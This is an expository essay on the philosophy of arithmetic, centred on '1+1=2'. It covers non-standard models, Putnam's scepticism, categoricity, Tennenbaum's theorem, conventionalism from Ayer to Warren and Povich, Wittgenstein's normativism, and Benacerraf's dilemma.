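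To apply the theorem, introduce a new name, "c", and add infinitely many sentences to the Peano axioms:

c≠0, c≠1, c≠2, c≠3, …

Any finite selection from this list mentions only finitely many numerals, so we can make it true in the standard model by letting "c" denote a number larger than any they name. By compactness, the whole list has a model. In that model, c differs from 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

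Since c isn't 0, it has a predecessor, which has its own predecessor, and so on without end. So c lies on a chain of elements with no beginning or end, above all the ordinary numbers. The element c+c lies on a higher chain, which no finite number of steps from c will reach.

The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem introduced non-standard models of set theory and arithmetic in papers that Gaifman dates from 1922 to 1934. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) proves that there are as many different countable non-standard models of Peano arithmetic as there are real numbers. (A countable model is one whose elements we can list in a sequence.) Adding more axioms doesn't rule out non-standard models, because the compactness argument still works if we replace the Peano axioms with the list of all arithmetical truths.

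### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1980) argued in *Models and Reality* that we could not single out the intended model even by saying more about the world in general, and not just about numbers.

Putnam started from a puzzle about sets. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a first-order theory in a countable language has a model, it has a countable one. Set theory proves that the real numbers are uncountable, meaning that no list contains all of them. Yet set theory, if consistent, has a countable model. This isn't a contradiction, because the list of the model's "real numbers" exists only outside the model. But "uncountable" doesn't have its intended meaning in that model, even though every axiom is true there.

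Putnam extended this to everything we believe. If we wrote down all of science and every measurement that anyone will ever make, some countable model would still fit all of it. If understanding a language is just a matter of using it, nothing seems to be left that could select the intended model. Adding a theory of reference, such as the theory that causal chains connect words with things, would only add more sentences, which would have unintended interpretations too. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" reply.

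The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes a related version in which we take any ideal theory, build a model of it, and project the model onto the objects in the world. The theory then counts as true, unless something makes this the wrong model.

Critics such as David Lewis answered that causal chains themselves, not sentences about them, are supposed to fix reference. If they do, someone who reinterprets the word "causation" has misinterpreted it. That seems right for words like "cat", but something other than causation would have to fix what numerals refer to. Putnam thought that platonists would have to appeal to a mysterious power of grasping mathematical objects. He preferred to say that we understand a mathematical sentence by knowing what would prove it.

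Another criticism applies directly to numbers. Sceptics who use this argument rely on first-order logic, whose formulas can have any finite length. To explain "finite", they need the natural numbers. Button and Walsh suggest that if we couldn't distinguish the standard model from the others, the sceptics couldn't say what a formula is, and so couldn't state the theorems they use. This makes the sceptical position unstable, but it doesn't explain how we refer to the standard model.

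### Dedekind and second-order logic

In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a mathematical logician who has never heard of numbers keeps misunderstanding them. Told that every number has a successor, the logician imagines two numbers that are each other's successors, so that SS0=0. The axiom that zero is not a successor excludes this. The logician then imagines that SSS0=S0, which the axiom that different numbers have different successors excludes. These axioms still allow a second chain of numbers, separate from the one that starts at 0.

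To exclude the second chain, the logician suggests a stronger principle of induction, which covers every property P. If 0 has P, and the successor of any number with P also has P, then all numbers have P. Being on the chain that starts at 0 is such a property, so every number must be on that chain. The induction axioms of first-order Peano arithmetic cover only properties that a formula in the language of arithmetic can express, and in a non-standard model no formula expresses this one. Second-order logic lets us say "for every property" without this restriction.

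Richard Dedekind had proved in 1888 that these axioms are categorical, which means that all their models are isomorphic. The isomorphism between two models pairs the zero of one with the zero of the other, and whenever it pairs x with y, it also pairs the successor of x with the successor of y. Induction in the first model shows that each of its elements has a partner, and induction in the second shows the same for that model. Because different elements have different successors, no two elements share a partner.

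Maddy and Väänänen (2023), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, write that Dedekind wanted to characterise the numbers without appealing to intuitions of space or time, and they think he succeeded. Dedekind knew the hard part was keeping out what he called "alien intruders". He told a critic that we can't do this by restricting the numbers to those we reach from the first in finitely many steps, because that would presuppose arithmetic.

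Dedekind's theorem depends on "for every property" covering every possible collection of elements. Logicians can also interpret the phrase as covering only some collections, and the usual rules of second-order logic remain valid. If the collection of ordinary numbers is left out, non-standard models are possible again. So the theorem helps only if we have already ruled out the restricted interpretation, and Putnam can ask how we did so. Several readers of the dialogue raised this problem. One complained that the appeal to properties only turned questions about what a number is into questions about what a property is.

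Other additions to first-order logic raise a similar problem. Button and Walsh consider a logic with a special symbol for "there are finitely many", and another with the infinitely long axiom that everything is 0, or S0, or SS0, and so on. Both exclude non-standard models. But we can't understand "finitely many", or that "and so on", unless we already grasp the sequence of natural numbers.

Stewart Shapiro and others reason in the opposite direction. They argue that mathematicians evidently do refer to a single structure, and first-order logic can't account for this, so we must understand something stronger. This is a good argument for anyone who accepts its first premise, but the sceptic doubts that premise.

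### Kurt and Michael

The American philosopher Charles Parsons proposed a version of Dedekind's theorem that avoids questions about interpretation. Suppose Kurt and Michael both do arithmetic, each with his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and they learn each other's words. Each can then prove, using only the rules of second-order logic, that if his numbers and the other's both obey the axioms, there is a structure-preserving match between the two sets of numbers.

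This result is called internal categoricity because Kurt and Michael prove it in the language they are using, without discussing what its sentences refer to. They therefore don't need to show that "for every property" has its full meaning. If they disagree about an arithmetical sentence, they can conclude that only one of them is right.

The proof requires Kurt and Michael each to apply induction to properties defined in the other's vocabulary, and Field has questioned whether Kurt may assume that Michael will do so. A more basic limitation is that the theorem doesn't mention reference, so Kurt and Michael might still mean different objects by "2". Button and Walsh think the theorem can't defeat Putnam's sceptic, and that it supports the intersubjectivity of arithmetic but not its objectivity. Maddy and Väänänen likewise conclude that categoricity arguments worked better for Dedekind's purposes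 than they do for this kind of modern metaphysics.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

The replies so far have relied on what we can say about numbers, but people also carry out additions, and this could help select the intended model.

We can label each element of a countable model with an ordinary number. Addition in the model is computable if, for some labelling, a program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable non-standard model of Peano arithmetic has computable operations. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2023) reworks several proofs of the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

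In outline, every non-standard model contains an element e that encodes a set of ordinary numbers no program can compute. The nth prime divides e exactly when n is in the set. Suppose a program could add in the model. To find out whether 5 divides e, it could go through the elements one by one, adding five copies of each, until the sum was e or fell short of e by less than 5. It could do the same for any other ordinary prime, and so compute the set, which is impossible.

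This suggests an attractive reply to Putnam. We have a method for adding any two numbers, so "+" must stand for a computable operation, and only the standard model has one. (Benacerraf had made a weaker demand in 1965, that we must be able to compute which of two numbers is larger, and later withdrew it. It would not have excluded all non-standard models, because some of them have a computable ordering.)

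*How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Pakhomov, 2022) adds a complication by constructing a theory with a single three-place relation in place of + and ×. The relation and the two operations can be defined in terms of each other, so in one sense the theory is only Peano arithmetic in different vocabulary. Yet it has a computable non-standard model. Tennenbaum's theorem therefore depends on taking addition and multiplication as the basic operations. It seems fair to reply that people add and multiply, and nobody calculates with Pakhomov's relation. Also, no theory equivalent to the full list of arithmetical truths has a computable non-standard model.

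The more serious problem is that "computable" is defined in terms of "finite", since a computable operation is one that a program can complete in a finite number of steps. A sceptic who thinks that "finite" has unintended interpretations will therefore say the same of "computable".

### Why 1+1=2 holds in all of these structures

The truth of "1+1=2" doesn't depend on any of these replies. The five-line derivation uses only the two addition axioms, x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y), the definitions of "1" and "2", and the rules for equality. So "1+1=2" is true in every structure that satisfies those two axioms, no matter which objects the structure contains, how many there are, or whether some are non-standard. The derivation doesn't use induction, so it doesn't matter what "for every property" covers. It uses only one instance of each addition axiom, so "1+1=2" would still hold if the axioms failed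 for larger numbers.

The meaning of "+" still matters to some extent. If it means "the larger of", the second axiom is false and so is "1+1=2". But someone who knows that the two axioms are true can conclude that "1+1=2" is true without knowing anything more about what "+" means.

The same axioms don't imply that 1+1 is not 3. Both axioms hold in a structure with only one element, which is its own successor and the sum of itself with itself, because both sides of each equation denote that element. Every other equation holds there for the same reason, including "1+1=3" and "0=1".

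The earlier refutation of 1+1=3 used two further axioms, that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, and it needs both. The one-element structure satisfies the second axiom, since it has only one number, but zero is its own successor there. Another structure has two elements, 0 and 1, and 1 is the successor of both. A sum is 0 if both numbers are 0, and otherwise it is 1. The addition axioms hold and zero is not a successor, but "2" and "3" both denote 1, so "1+1=3" is true again.

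| Structure | What "2" denotes | "1+1=2" | "1+1=3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie's sets | {∅,{∅}} | True | False |
| Johnny's sets | {{∅}} | True | False |
| Numbers with two and seven swapped | Seven | True | False |
| Natural numbers with a and b added | Two | True | False |
| 0 and 1, where 1 is its own successor | One | True | True |
| A single element | That element | True | True |

Once we include all the axioms of Q, we can prove every correct equation about the sum of particular numbers and refute every incorrect one, as we refuted 1+1=3. Each of these equations therefore has the same truth value in every model of the axioms.

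### Sentences the axioms leave undecided

Putnam asked why mathematicians should care that a theory has many models if all the models satisfy the same sentences. Mathematicians want to know which sentences are true, not which objects the sentences are about. He answered that the models don't all satisfy the same sentences. If only our theory and observations select the intended models, any sentence they leave undecided is true in some of those models and false in others. In Putnam's view, such a sentence has no definite truth value.

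Gödel's incompleteness theorem provides sentences of this kind for arithmetic. Gödel used numbers as codes for formulas and derivations, and constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the chosen axioms don't imply it. If the axioms are true of the natural numbers, they can't imply this sentence, because they would then imply a falsehood. So the sentence is true, and the axioms don't imply its negation either.

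Reference matters for a second arithmetical sentence: no number is the code of a derivation of 0=1 from the Peano axioms. This amounts to saying that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove this sentence. The sentence must then be false in some model of the axioms.

That model contains an element that passes the arithmetical test for being the code of a derivation of 0=1. But there is no such derivation, so the element can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. It must be non-standard, and the "derivation" it encodes would have a non-standard number of lines, so nobody could write it down.

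So the truth of "no number encodes a contradiction" depends on whether "number" covers only the ordinary numbers. If it does, the sentence is true. If nothing excludes the non-standard elements, Putnam's reasoning implies that the sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Someone who accepts Dedekind's second-order axioms in their full sense can avoid this conclusion, because all models of those axioms are isomorphic and so the same arithmetical sentences are true in each. The problem doesn't arise for "1+1=2", which is true whether or not the non-standard elements are included.

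### Agreement about numbers, disagreement about truth

Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction Is Not Absolute*, argue that fixing the structure of the natural numbers does not thereby fix every arithmetical truth. They prove that two models of set theory can have exactly the same natural numbers, with the same addition, multiplication and ordering, while some arithmetical sentence is true according to one model and false according to the other.

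Set theory can express Tarski's definition of truth, so each model of set theory has its own collection of "true sentences of arithmetic". Hamkins and Yang start with a model M whose natural numbers include non-standard elements. Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic can't define arithmetical truth. They use this result to find two sentences in M that share every property a formula of arithmetic can express, although one is true in M and the other is false.

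Because the two sentences are so alike, some rearrangement of M's numbers preserves all sums and products but moves the code of the false sentence to the place of the true one. Hamkins and Yang make a copy of M with its numbers rearranged this way. The copy has the same number structure as M, but the sentence that is true in M is false in the copy.

Two models of set theory with the same natural numbers can't disagree about "1+1=2". The arithmetic sentences they can disagree about have non-standard length, so the models treat them as sentences, but nobody could write them out. Hamkins and Yang point out that the truth of a sentence of ordinary finite length can't vary while the number structure stays the same. We can prove this by induction, following Tarski's rules from the simplest sentences to more complex ones. The result also covers the sentence saying that Peano arithmetic is consistent,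 so two models of set theory can disagree about that sentence only if they have different natural numbers.

Hamkins and Yang have a similar result in which the models agree about all sums but disagree about a product. Again, this can happen only with non-standard numbers, because we can work out a product of ordinary numbers by repeated addition.

Hamkins and Yang direct their argument at philosophers such as Solomon Feferman, who held that we have a completely clear conception of the natural numbers and that all arithmetical statements are therefore definite. One could object that the example relies on models with non-standard numbers, which Feferman did not have in mind. Hamkins and Yang reply that "standard" is then an extra assumption, and that Feferman would have to explain what makes it definite. This demand is reasonable, though it is also hard to state their theorem without using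 the idea of an ordinary finite sentence.

The logician Roman Kossak objected that the disputed sentence changes its meaning between the two models, since in the copy it plays the part that the other sentence played in M. Hamkins and Yang answer that the sentence has exactly the same grammatical form in both models and is about the same numbers, so its meaning is the same and only its truth value differs. They also describe a pair of models, due to James Schmerl, that are not related by any such rearrangement. We could try to settle the matter for an ordinary sentence by asking how people use it, but nobody can use a sentence of non-standard length, so it is hard to know what would count as evidence for either view.

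## Whether conventions make arithmetic true

"1+1=2" is true in every structure that satisfies the two addition axioms, x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y). Conventionalists hold that the axioms are true because people use "+" according to them, and that the axioms don't have to match anything beyond that use.

This would make it easy to understand how we can know that 1+1=2 without doing experiments. It also seems to imply that we could have made 1+1=2 false, which is harder to believe.

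### What conventionalists claim

Conventionalism claims that our rules for using symbols determine what "1+1=2" says, and that the same rules fully explain why it is true. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. Warren states the second for logic in *Logical Conventionalism*, and holds the same view of mathematics. On this view, nothing in the world besides those rules helps make "1+1=2" true, whereas "Snow is white" is true partly because of what English speakers mean by it and partly because of the colour of snow.

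Warren rejects two cruder versions of conventionalism. The first says that "1+1=2" describes our conventions, just as "English speakers call the number after one 'two'" does. But how people use words is a fact about human behaviour, which could have been different. The second says that "1+1=2" is itself a rule, like "Drive on the left". But rules are neither true nor false, and "1+1=2" is true.

### Ayer and Carnap

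The British philosopher A. J. Ayer made the view famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), after attending meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers with close ties to science. He held that all mathematical truths follow from conventions that define the symbols. Schroeder (2018), in *On some standard objections to mathematical conventionalism*, explains how this works for Kant's example, 7+5=12. We define each number after 1 as the previous number plus 1, so "1+1=2" is the definition of "2". We then replace the symbols in 7+5=12 with their definitions until the two sides match. As in Leibniz's proof, we also need a rule for regrouping, but Ayer could count that as another convention.

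Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, drew a more radical conclusion in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). His principle of tolerance lets people adopt any system of rules, provided they state it clearly. He wrote, "let any postulates and any rules of inference be chosen arbitrarily", and held that the choice then determines what the symbols mean. According to Koellner's *Carnap on the Foundations of Logic and Mathematics*, this makes every consistent system equally legitimate. We can ask what follows in a system and how useful it is for science, but not whether it is the correct one.

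Carnap would therefore not object to someone adding "1+1=3" to the two addition axioms, since the result is consistent. He would say that the symbols now have a different meaning. But this person can't also keep the two axioms about successors that rule out 1+1=3, because people can't choose whether their axioms conflict.

Carnap also argued that mathematical truths have no content, so two systems of mathematics can't really contradict each other. He first sorts words into logical and descriptive ones. A sentence with descriptive words lacks content only if it stays true whatever we put in their place. Koellner objects that the sorting determines the result. "1+1=2" has no content if "1", "+" and "2" are logical, but it has content if they are descriptive, because replacing "2" with "3" makes it false. Carnap chose the sorting that gave the answer he wanted, but had no argument for that choice.

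### Quine's regress

In *Truth by Convention*, Quine (1936) began with definitions, which he regarded as mere abbreviations. For example, "kilometre" is short for "thousand metres". Kilimanjaro is more than five thousand metres high, so it is also more than five kilometres high. The definition lets us infer the second truth from the first, but the first is true because of the mountain. Similarly, if "2" is short for "1+1", then "1+1=2" is short for "1+1=1+1". That is true because everything is identical with itself, which is a law of logic, and not because of the definition. So Ayer's account works only if conventions also explain why the laws of logic are true.

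Quine argued that they can't, at least if we have to state the conventions first:

1. There are infinitely many logical truths, so we can't adopt a separate convention for each.
2. We therefore need general conventions, such as "Every sentence of the form 'a=a' is true".
3. To apply this one, we have to reason that "1+1=1+1" has the form "a=a", and is therefore true.
4. This reasoning already uses logic. If it needs a convention of its own, we must reason again to apply that convention, and so on without end.

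Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) connect this regress with Carroll's story about the Tortoise. Quine also noted that nobody could explain the conventions for words like "if" and "every" to someone who didn't already understand such words. (Morris, in *Quine against Lewis (and Carnap) on Truth by Convention*, argues that Quine's original target was the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, and that Quine only later came to see the objections as counting against Carnap.)

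### Conventions that nobody states

The usual reply is that people can follow conventions without stating them. Schroeder points out that children learn their first language by imitation and practice, yet its grammar is still conventional. Quine anticipated this reply and conceded that it fits what people actually do. But he doubted that it explained anything, because if nobody ever laid down the conventions of logic, calling logic conventional seems to add nothing to saying that people firmly accept it.

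Schroeder answers that people also firmly accept plenty of facts about the world, so firm acceptance doesn't make something a convention. The difference lies in how we correct people who deviate. If a child says "8" straight after "6", we can only reply that people say "7" there. But nobody had agreed that 7,957×23,249=184,992,293 before Schroeder worked it out, and we accept it because the procedure for multiplying gives that result. So the rules of arithmetic are conventions, while most sums and products are consequences of them. "1+1=2" is a convention if we teach "2" as the name for 1+1, but in the five-line derivation it is a consequence, and the convention is only that "2" comes after "1".

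The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected in 1959 that conventionalists can't explain why conventions have consequences. Schroeder replies that rules of inference are conventions too, and that they determine what counts as a consequence.

Warren has worked out this approach in the most detail. Warren treats conventions as regularities in how people use language. If I announce that "dog" means cat but go on using the word as before, its meaning doesn't change. Warren also holds that whatever basic rules people follow give their words meaning and are automatically valid in their language, with no further test to pass.

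To apply this to arithmetic, Warren turns the Peano axioms into rules of inference. Someone who writes S(S0+0) in place of S0+S0 follows the rule for "+" without having to state it or reason from it, so Quine's regress never starts.

This account requires that people really are following this rule and not some other, which is what Kripke's sceptic doubted. According to Sider's *Warren's Conventionalism*, Warren takes conforming to a rule to be a complex fact about people's dispositions. So Warren, too, faces the difficulty of explaining why Ann's sober answers to "1+1" count and her drunken ones don't.

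In *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, Golan argues that the view is imprecise in another way, because conventionalists haven't said how they treat certain rules. These rules only ever lead from theorems to theorems, but can't be derived from the basic rules. This problem doesn't affect 1+1=2, because every step in its proof uses a basic rule.

### Whether a convention can make it so

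Even if Quine's regress fails, many philosophers think that conventions are the wrong kind of thing to explain why one and one make two. Povich (2024), in *Rules to Infinity*, discusses a well-known argument for this. Applied to our sentence, it goes as follows:

1. "1+1=2" is true exactly when what it says is the case.
2. It says that one and one make two.
3. No convention makes it the case that one and one make two.
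4. So no convention makes "1+1=2" true.

On this view, conventions give the sentence only its meaning, as they do for "Snow is white". Everyone already agreed that a sentence's truth depends on its meaning in this trivial way.

Warren rejects the third step, which sounds obvious because it suggests that people created a fact by agreeing on something. Conventionalists claim only that our rules explain why one and one make two, and Warren finds it much less obvious that the rules don't explain this.

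Warren agrees that if we had adopted different rules, one and one would still have made two, and only the meaning of the string "1+1=2" would have been different. Povich sees this as a problem for Warren's claim that our rules explain why 1+1=2. If a short circuit explains a fire, we expect that there would have been no fire without it, but 1+1=2 would have been true whatever rules we had.

Povich's solution is to distinguish two ways of thinking about people with other rules. If we describe them in our own language, one and one make two in their world as well. If we imagine adopting their rules and speaking as they do, different sentences become necessary truths. Arithmetic depends on convention only in the second sense.

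Other philosophers with a similar outlook object that nobody denies this kind of dependence. A platonist would agree that people who spoke differently would treat different sentences as necessary. Povich replies that a platonist can't accept the conventionalist's further claim that necessity is nothing more than this dependence, so people who choose other rules aren't getting anything wrong.

That distinguishes the two views, but it doesn't give the platonist a reason to accept conventionalism. The conventionalist's best argument is probably the derivation, which takes five lines and uses only rules for "+", "=" and the numerals, so it is hard to say what a further fact about numbers would add.

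### Consistency is not up to us

Koellner argues that Carnap's tolerance of every consistent system is undermined by the fact that whether a system is consistent is itself a question of arithmetic. Gödel's coding turns "these axioms never lead to a contradiction" into a claim about numbers. We can't then say that this claim is true or false when it is about derivations but a matter of convenience when it is about numbers.

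Koellner also argues that some consistent systems imply falsehoods. Consider sentences saying that every number passes a certain test, one that a computer could carry out. Incompleteness guarantees that some consistent system strong enough to carry out such tests can neither prove nor refute some sentence of this kind. That sentence must be true, because if some number failed the test, the system could show this by calculating, and so refute the sentence. Adding the sentence's negation to the system leaves it consistent, but the enlarged system implies something false.

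These questions can even have physical consequences. In classical mechanics, one could arrange perfect mirrors so that a particle bouncing between them reaches a certain point only if a particular set theory is inconsistent. Nobody can decide by convention where the particle goes. (Koellner offers a more down-to-earth question for those who dislike ideal mirrors, which is whether anyone will ever write down a correct proof of a contradiction from the axioms.)

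Warren considers a community of Plutonians who accept the axioms of Robinson's Q and add a sentence that we would read as "Q is inconsistent". If Q is consistent, so is their system. Warren says the Plutonians mean something else by this sentence, and so don't disagree with us. Povich agrees, and would say the same of Plutonians who accept "2+2=5". This is a good answer to the objection that one community must be wrong, but it doesn't explain what makes Q consistent in our sense of the word.

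Warren and Povich are both conventionalists, but they disagree about whether the consequences of our rules are conventional too. Warren thinks people choose the rules, but what follows from them is a matter of fact. People invented chess, for example, but it is a matter of fact whether a king and two knights can give checkmate. Povich replies that such facts also follow from the rules, so they are as conventional as the rest of mathematics. He argues that we can't change whether a system is consistent, but only because a system with different consequences would be a different system. We can't change whether 3 is prime either, yet Warren counts that as conventional.

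Povich seems right that Warren can't easily treat the two cases differently. But that could equally be a reason to think that neither is conventional. When Frege adopted Basic Law V, he did not know that it led to a contradiction. Russell discovered the contradiction, and Frege could not have prevented it by deciding otherwise.

The problem hardly affects 1+1=2, since the two addition axioms are consistent: a structure with only one element satisfies them. The problem matters more for the claim that 1+1 is not 3, because the extra axioms we need for that claim are true only in infinite structures. It is much less obvious that adopting these axioms could make them consistent.

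### A standard for judging counts

Povich's own view, called "normativism", is that mathematical sentences express rules for using concepts. "3 is prime", for instance, expresses a rule that lets us go from "there are three particles" to "there are a prime number of particles". Likewise, "1+1=2" lets us go from "there is one passenger on the left seat, one on the right, and nobody else" to "there are two passengers".

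Povich distinguishes the function of "1+1=2", which is to express a rule, from its meaning, which comes from its role in inference. This position resembles the crude view that the sentence is a rule and so can't be true. An old objection to the crude view is that "If 1+1=2, then the bill is wrong" contains the same sentence but doesn't lay down any rule for sums. Povich answers that "1+1=2" has the same meaning after "if" as anywhere else, and that it can be true in the ordinary sense.

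The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, who called mathematics "a network of norms". If we put one marble into a box that looks empty, then another, and count three, we say that we miscounted or that a third marble was already there, not that one and one sometimes make three. We would say this even if we counted ten more times and found no mistake. So we use 1+1=2 as a standard for judging counts, not as a prediction that a count could refute.

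Wright notes that geometry used to have a similar status. But light travelling over galactic distances doesn't always behave as Euclid's geometry requires, so we now apply that geometry only where space is Euclidean. Nobody thinks arithmetic needs such a restriction, under which one marble and another would make two only if the marbles were "arithmetical".

### What gives the sum its authority

To explain what entitles us to trust a sum more than any number of careful counts, Wright looks at how children become convinced of sums rather than at derivations, which start from assumptions that would need the same authority. A child can see that 2+3=5 from a row of five matchsticks, and that 1+1=2 from a row of two. But the child has looked at one row on one occasion, while the conclusion also covers other matchsticks, matchsticks scattered on the floor, and even sounds and days of the week, which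 can't form a row.

The most promising explanation Wright considers is that the child sees the row as an example of a type. Every properly drawn capital H has three lines and four right angles. We know this without inspecting every H, because a shape without them wouldn't be an H. Perhaps a pair is also a type, and part of being a pair is consisting of one thing and another.

Wright finds two gaps in this explanation. First, the types we learn from pictures are shapes, but sums also apply to things that have no shape. Second, we often notice features of a type that nobody mentioned when explaining it, and we have no good account of how we do this. For example, someone who has learned from pictures what a cube is can work out that it has twelve edges without deducing this from a definition. The first gap remains for 1+1=2, but the second seems small, since it is hard to explain what a pair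 is without mentioning one thing and another.

Wittgenstein thought that there was no insight to explain. He imagined drawing a "hand" of five strokes and a "pentacle", a five-pointed star, and joining each stroke to a point of the star. We feel that we have discovered something about every hand and every pentacle. According to Wittgenstein, who wrote that "the mathematician creates essences", the picture has instead persuaded us to adopt a rule. From now on, if someone matches a hand with a pentacle and has a stroke left over, we will say that they made a mistake.

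Wright doesn't claim this is proved. We might have a unique ability to recognise such truths, in which case it would be unreasonable to demand an explanation in more familiar terms. But we would still want evidence that the ability tracks facts. We know bats can locate objects by echo because we can check where the objects are, but we have no independent way to check facts about sums. Widespread agreement isn't enough either, because people could agree just as widely about what is funny.

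Wright concludes that nobody has yet shown that the authority of arithmetic rests on knowledge, and that it may not need to. To plan together, people have to reason about situations that haven't happened, which requires principles they all trust in advance. Wittgenstein called this "the deep need for the convention".

This explains why we need some standard, but not why the standard is 1+1=2 rather than 1+1=3. If a community counted marbles as we do but insisted that 1+1=3, then nearly every time they put one marble with another, they would have to say that one had gone missing. Wittgenstein admitted that the rule depends on people almost always getting the same result, and that otherwise "the ground would be cut away". So even if 1+1=2 is a norm, it isn't arbitrary in the way driving on the left is. The behaviour of marbles gives us a good reason to adopt it, though Wittgenstein would deny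 that marbles make it true.

### If several systems are legitimate

For Warren, a theory counts as conventionalist only if it leads to pluralism, the view that different systems of rules can be equally legitimate. Non-conventionalists can also accept pluralism in some cases. Koellner agrees with Carnap that there is no real dispute between Peano arithmetic and a theory of sets without the axiom of infinity, because we can translate each into the other. The choice between them is a matter of convenience.

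Carnap explained in 1939 that we can choose any consistent rules if we write them down before looking for an interpretation, but that the rules are right or wrong if we give the symbols a meaning first. We are free to adopt "1+1=3" if the symbols have no meaning yet, but not if we already use "+" for the number of things in two separate groups taken together. Koellner objects that this does not settle the serious disputes, because mathematicians can give the symbols of set theory the same meanings, by Tarski's rules, and still disagree about the axiom of choice, though there is no comparable dispute about small sums.

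Even for the most tolerant pluralist, what follows from each system's axioms is objective. From x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y) we get 1+1=2. If we replace the first axiom with x+0=Sx, we get 1+1=3. Someone who uses only the first system can check the derivation in the second. Whether one system can be translated into another is also objective, as is whether a system's sums match the counts we get with marbles.

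It would be difficult to be a pluralist about these facts too. The first system gives SS0 for S0+S0, not SSS0. To check this, we have to tell a string with two S's from one with three, and recognise that one S and another S are two. Someone who says that what each system implies is a matter of fact has already accepted some facts about how many marks a string contains. Those facts don't depend on which system we choose, and some of them look very much like 1+1=2.

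## What, if anything, 1+1=2 is about

Judging by its grammar, "1+1=2" is about numbers, and philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist. The equation is not about sheep or passengers, or about the marks used to write it. An example of a fact about marks is that the string "S0+S0=SS0" contains four S's.

The simplest view takes the grammar of 1+1=2 at face value. On this view, which Maddy (1990) describes for 2+2=4, the numerals name objects, "plus" names an operation, and the sentence is true because the operation takes 2 and 2 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines platonism as the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract, and don't depend on anyone's thought, language or practices. An abstract object has no location in space or time and no effects on anything.

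An argument that goes back to Frege starts from the premise that "1+1=2" contains names for numbers. A sentence containing names can be true only if the names refer to something. Since "1+1=2" is true, numbers exist. Grammar supports the first premise, because "Eleven is prime" seems to have the same structure as "Evelyn is tall", and "Evelyn" is a name. A further argument holds that numbers are abstract, in the sense that they have no location. If they had locations, mathematicians ought to be looking for them, as zoologists look for animals, and they are not.

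### Benacerraf's dilemma

In *Mathematical Truth*, Benacerraf (1973) set two requirements for any account of mathematical truth. It should explain truth in mathematics in the same way as truth in the rest of the language, and it should be compatible with people knowing some mathematics. He thought nearly every account met one requirement by failing the other.

The first requirement comes from comparing two sentences:

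- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

"Mathematical Truth" (Benacerraf 1973) compares the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1+2+4+7+14 does.) The first sentence is true because of how certain cities are related to New York. The second has the same form, so it should be true because of how certain numbers are related to 17. Tarski's rules treat both sentences this way, and they likewise make the truth of "1+1=2" depend on what its numerals denote.

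But this makes knowledge difficult to explain. In Benacerraf's example of ordinary knowledge, Hermione knows that the black object she is holding is a truffle. Normally, she believes this partly because it is a truffle, which she has seen, held and perhaps smelled. If the number two has no effects, it can't help explain in the same way why people believe that 1+1=2.

The alternative is to tie truth to proof, for instance by defining a true sentence as one we can derive from certain axioms. This makes knowledge easy to explain, because people can check a derivation, and the one for 1+1=2 takes only five lines. It is harder to explain why a sentence with a derivation should count as true. We could call any sentences we liked "true", such as those containing an even number of horseshoes (an old logical sign for "if"), without learning anything about truth. Benacerraf thinks the connection between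 proof and truth has to depend on what the words refer to. Accounts based on proof, among which he includes conventionalism, leave this out.

A derivation from true axioms always has a true conclusion. To use this to show that 1+1=2 is true, we need x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y) to be true of numbers, and then we have to explain how anybody knows that they are.

Bertrand Russell compared postulating what we want to theft, because it avoids the honest work of proving it. Benacerraf thought the comparison was too generous, because a thief at least gets what he steals, whereas postulating a statement does not make it true.

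Kurt Gödel accepted that we need some link to mathematical objects and proposed that we have something like a perception of sets, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf found the comparison with perception weak, because we have at least the beginnings of an explanation of how sight puts us in touch with physical objects, but none of how intuition puts us in touch with sets. Gödel also suggested testing new axioms by their consequences for ordinary computations. But if even the simplest computations are about abstract objects, we still need to explain how we came to know about those objects.

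### Field's version

Few philosophers now accept this argument as Benacerraf stated it, because it relies on the theory that knowing about something requires a causal connection with it. *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane, 2016) notes that the theory's originator, Alvin Goldman, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later gave it up. The theory also has trouble explaining knowledge of general truths and distant events.

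In 1989 Field restated the problem without assuming any theory of knowledge. If platonism is right and mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are nearly all true, then those beliefs match the facts about objects outside space and time remarkably well. If nobody could explain this match even in principle, that would be a reason to doubt the beliefs.

Suppose, for comparison, that somebody has thousands of detailed beliefs about the cards in a sealed vault. We would stop trusting these beliefs, however plausible they seemed at first, if we became convinced that nothing could connect them with the cards.

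Field lets platonists assume that 1+1=2 without first refuting a sceptic, just as scientists who explain why vision is reliable assume that they have seen their instruments correctly. Platonists have to explain why people believe that 1+1=2, in a way that shows it isn't just luck that the belief is true. Proofs reduce the task, because if we reason correctly, only our belief in the axioms needs explaining. But the two addition axioms are also supposed to be about abstract objects, so the same problem arises for them.

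A natural reply is that no luck is involved, since 1+1=2 could not have been false. Clarke-Doane develops this idea. A belief is "safe" if we couldn't easily have had a false one instead, whether because the facts were different or because we believed something different. The facts of arithmetic couldn't easily have been different, and perhaps our most basic mathematical beliefs couldn't have been either, if evolution made them inevitable. In that case, our belief in 1+1=2 is safe even if platonism is true.

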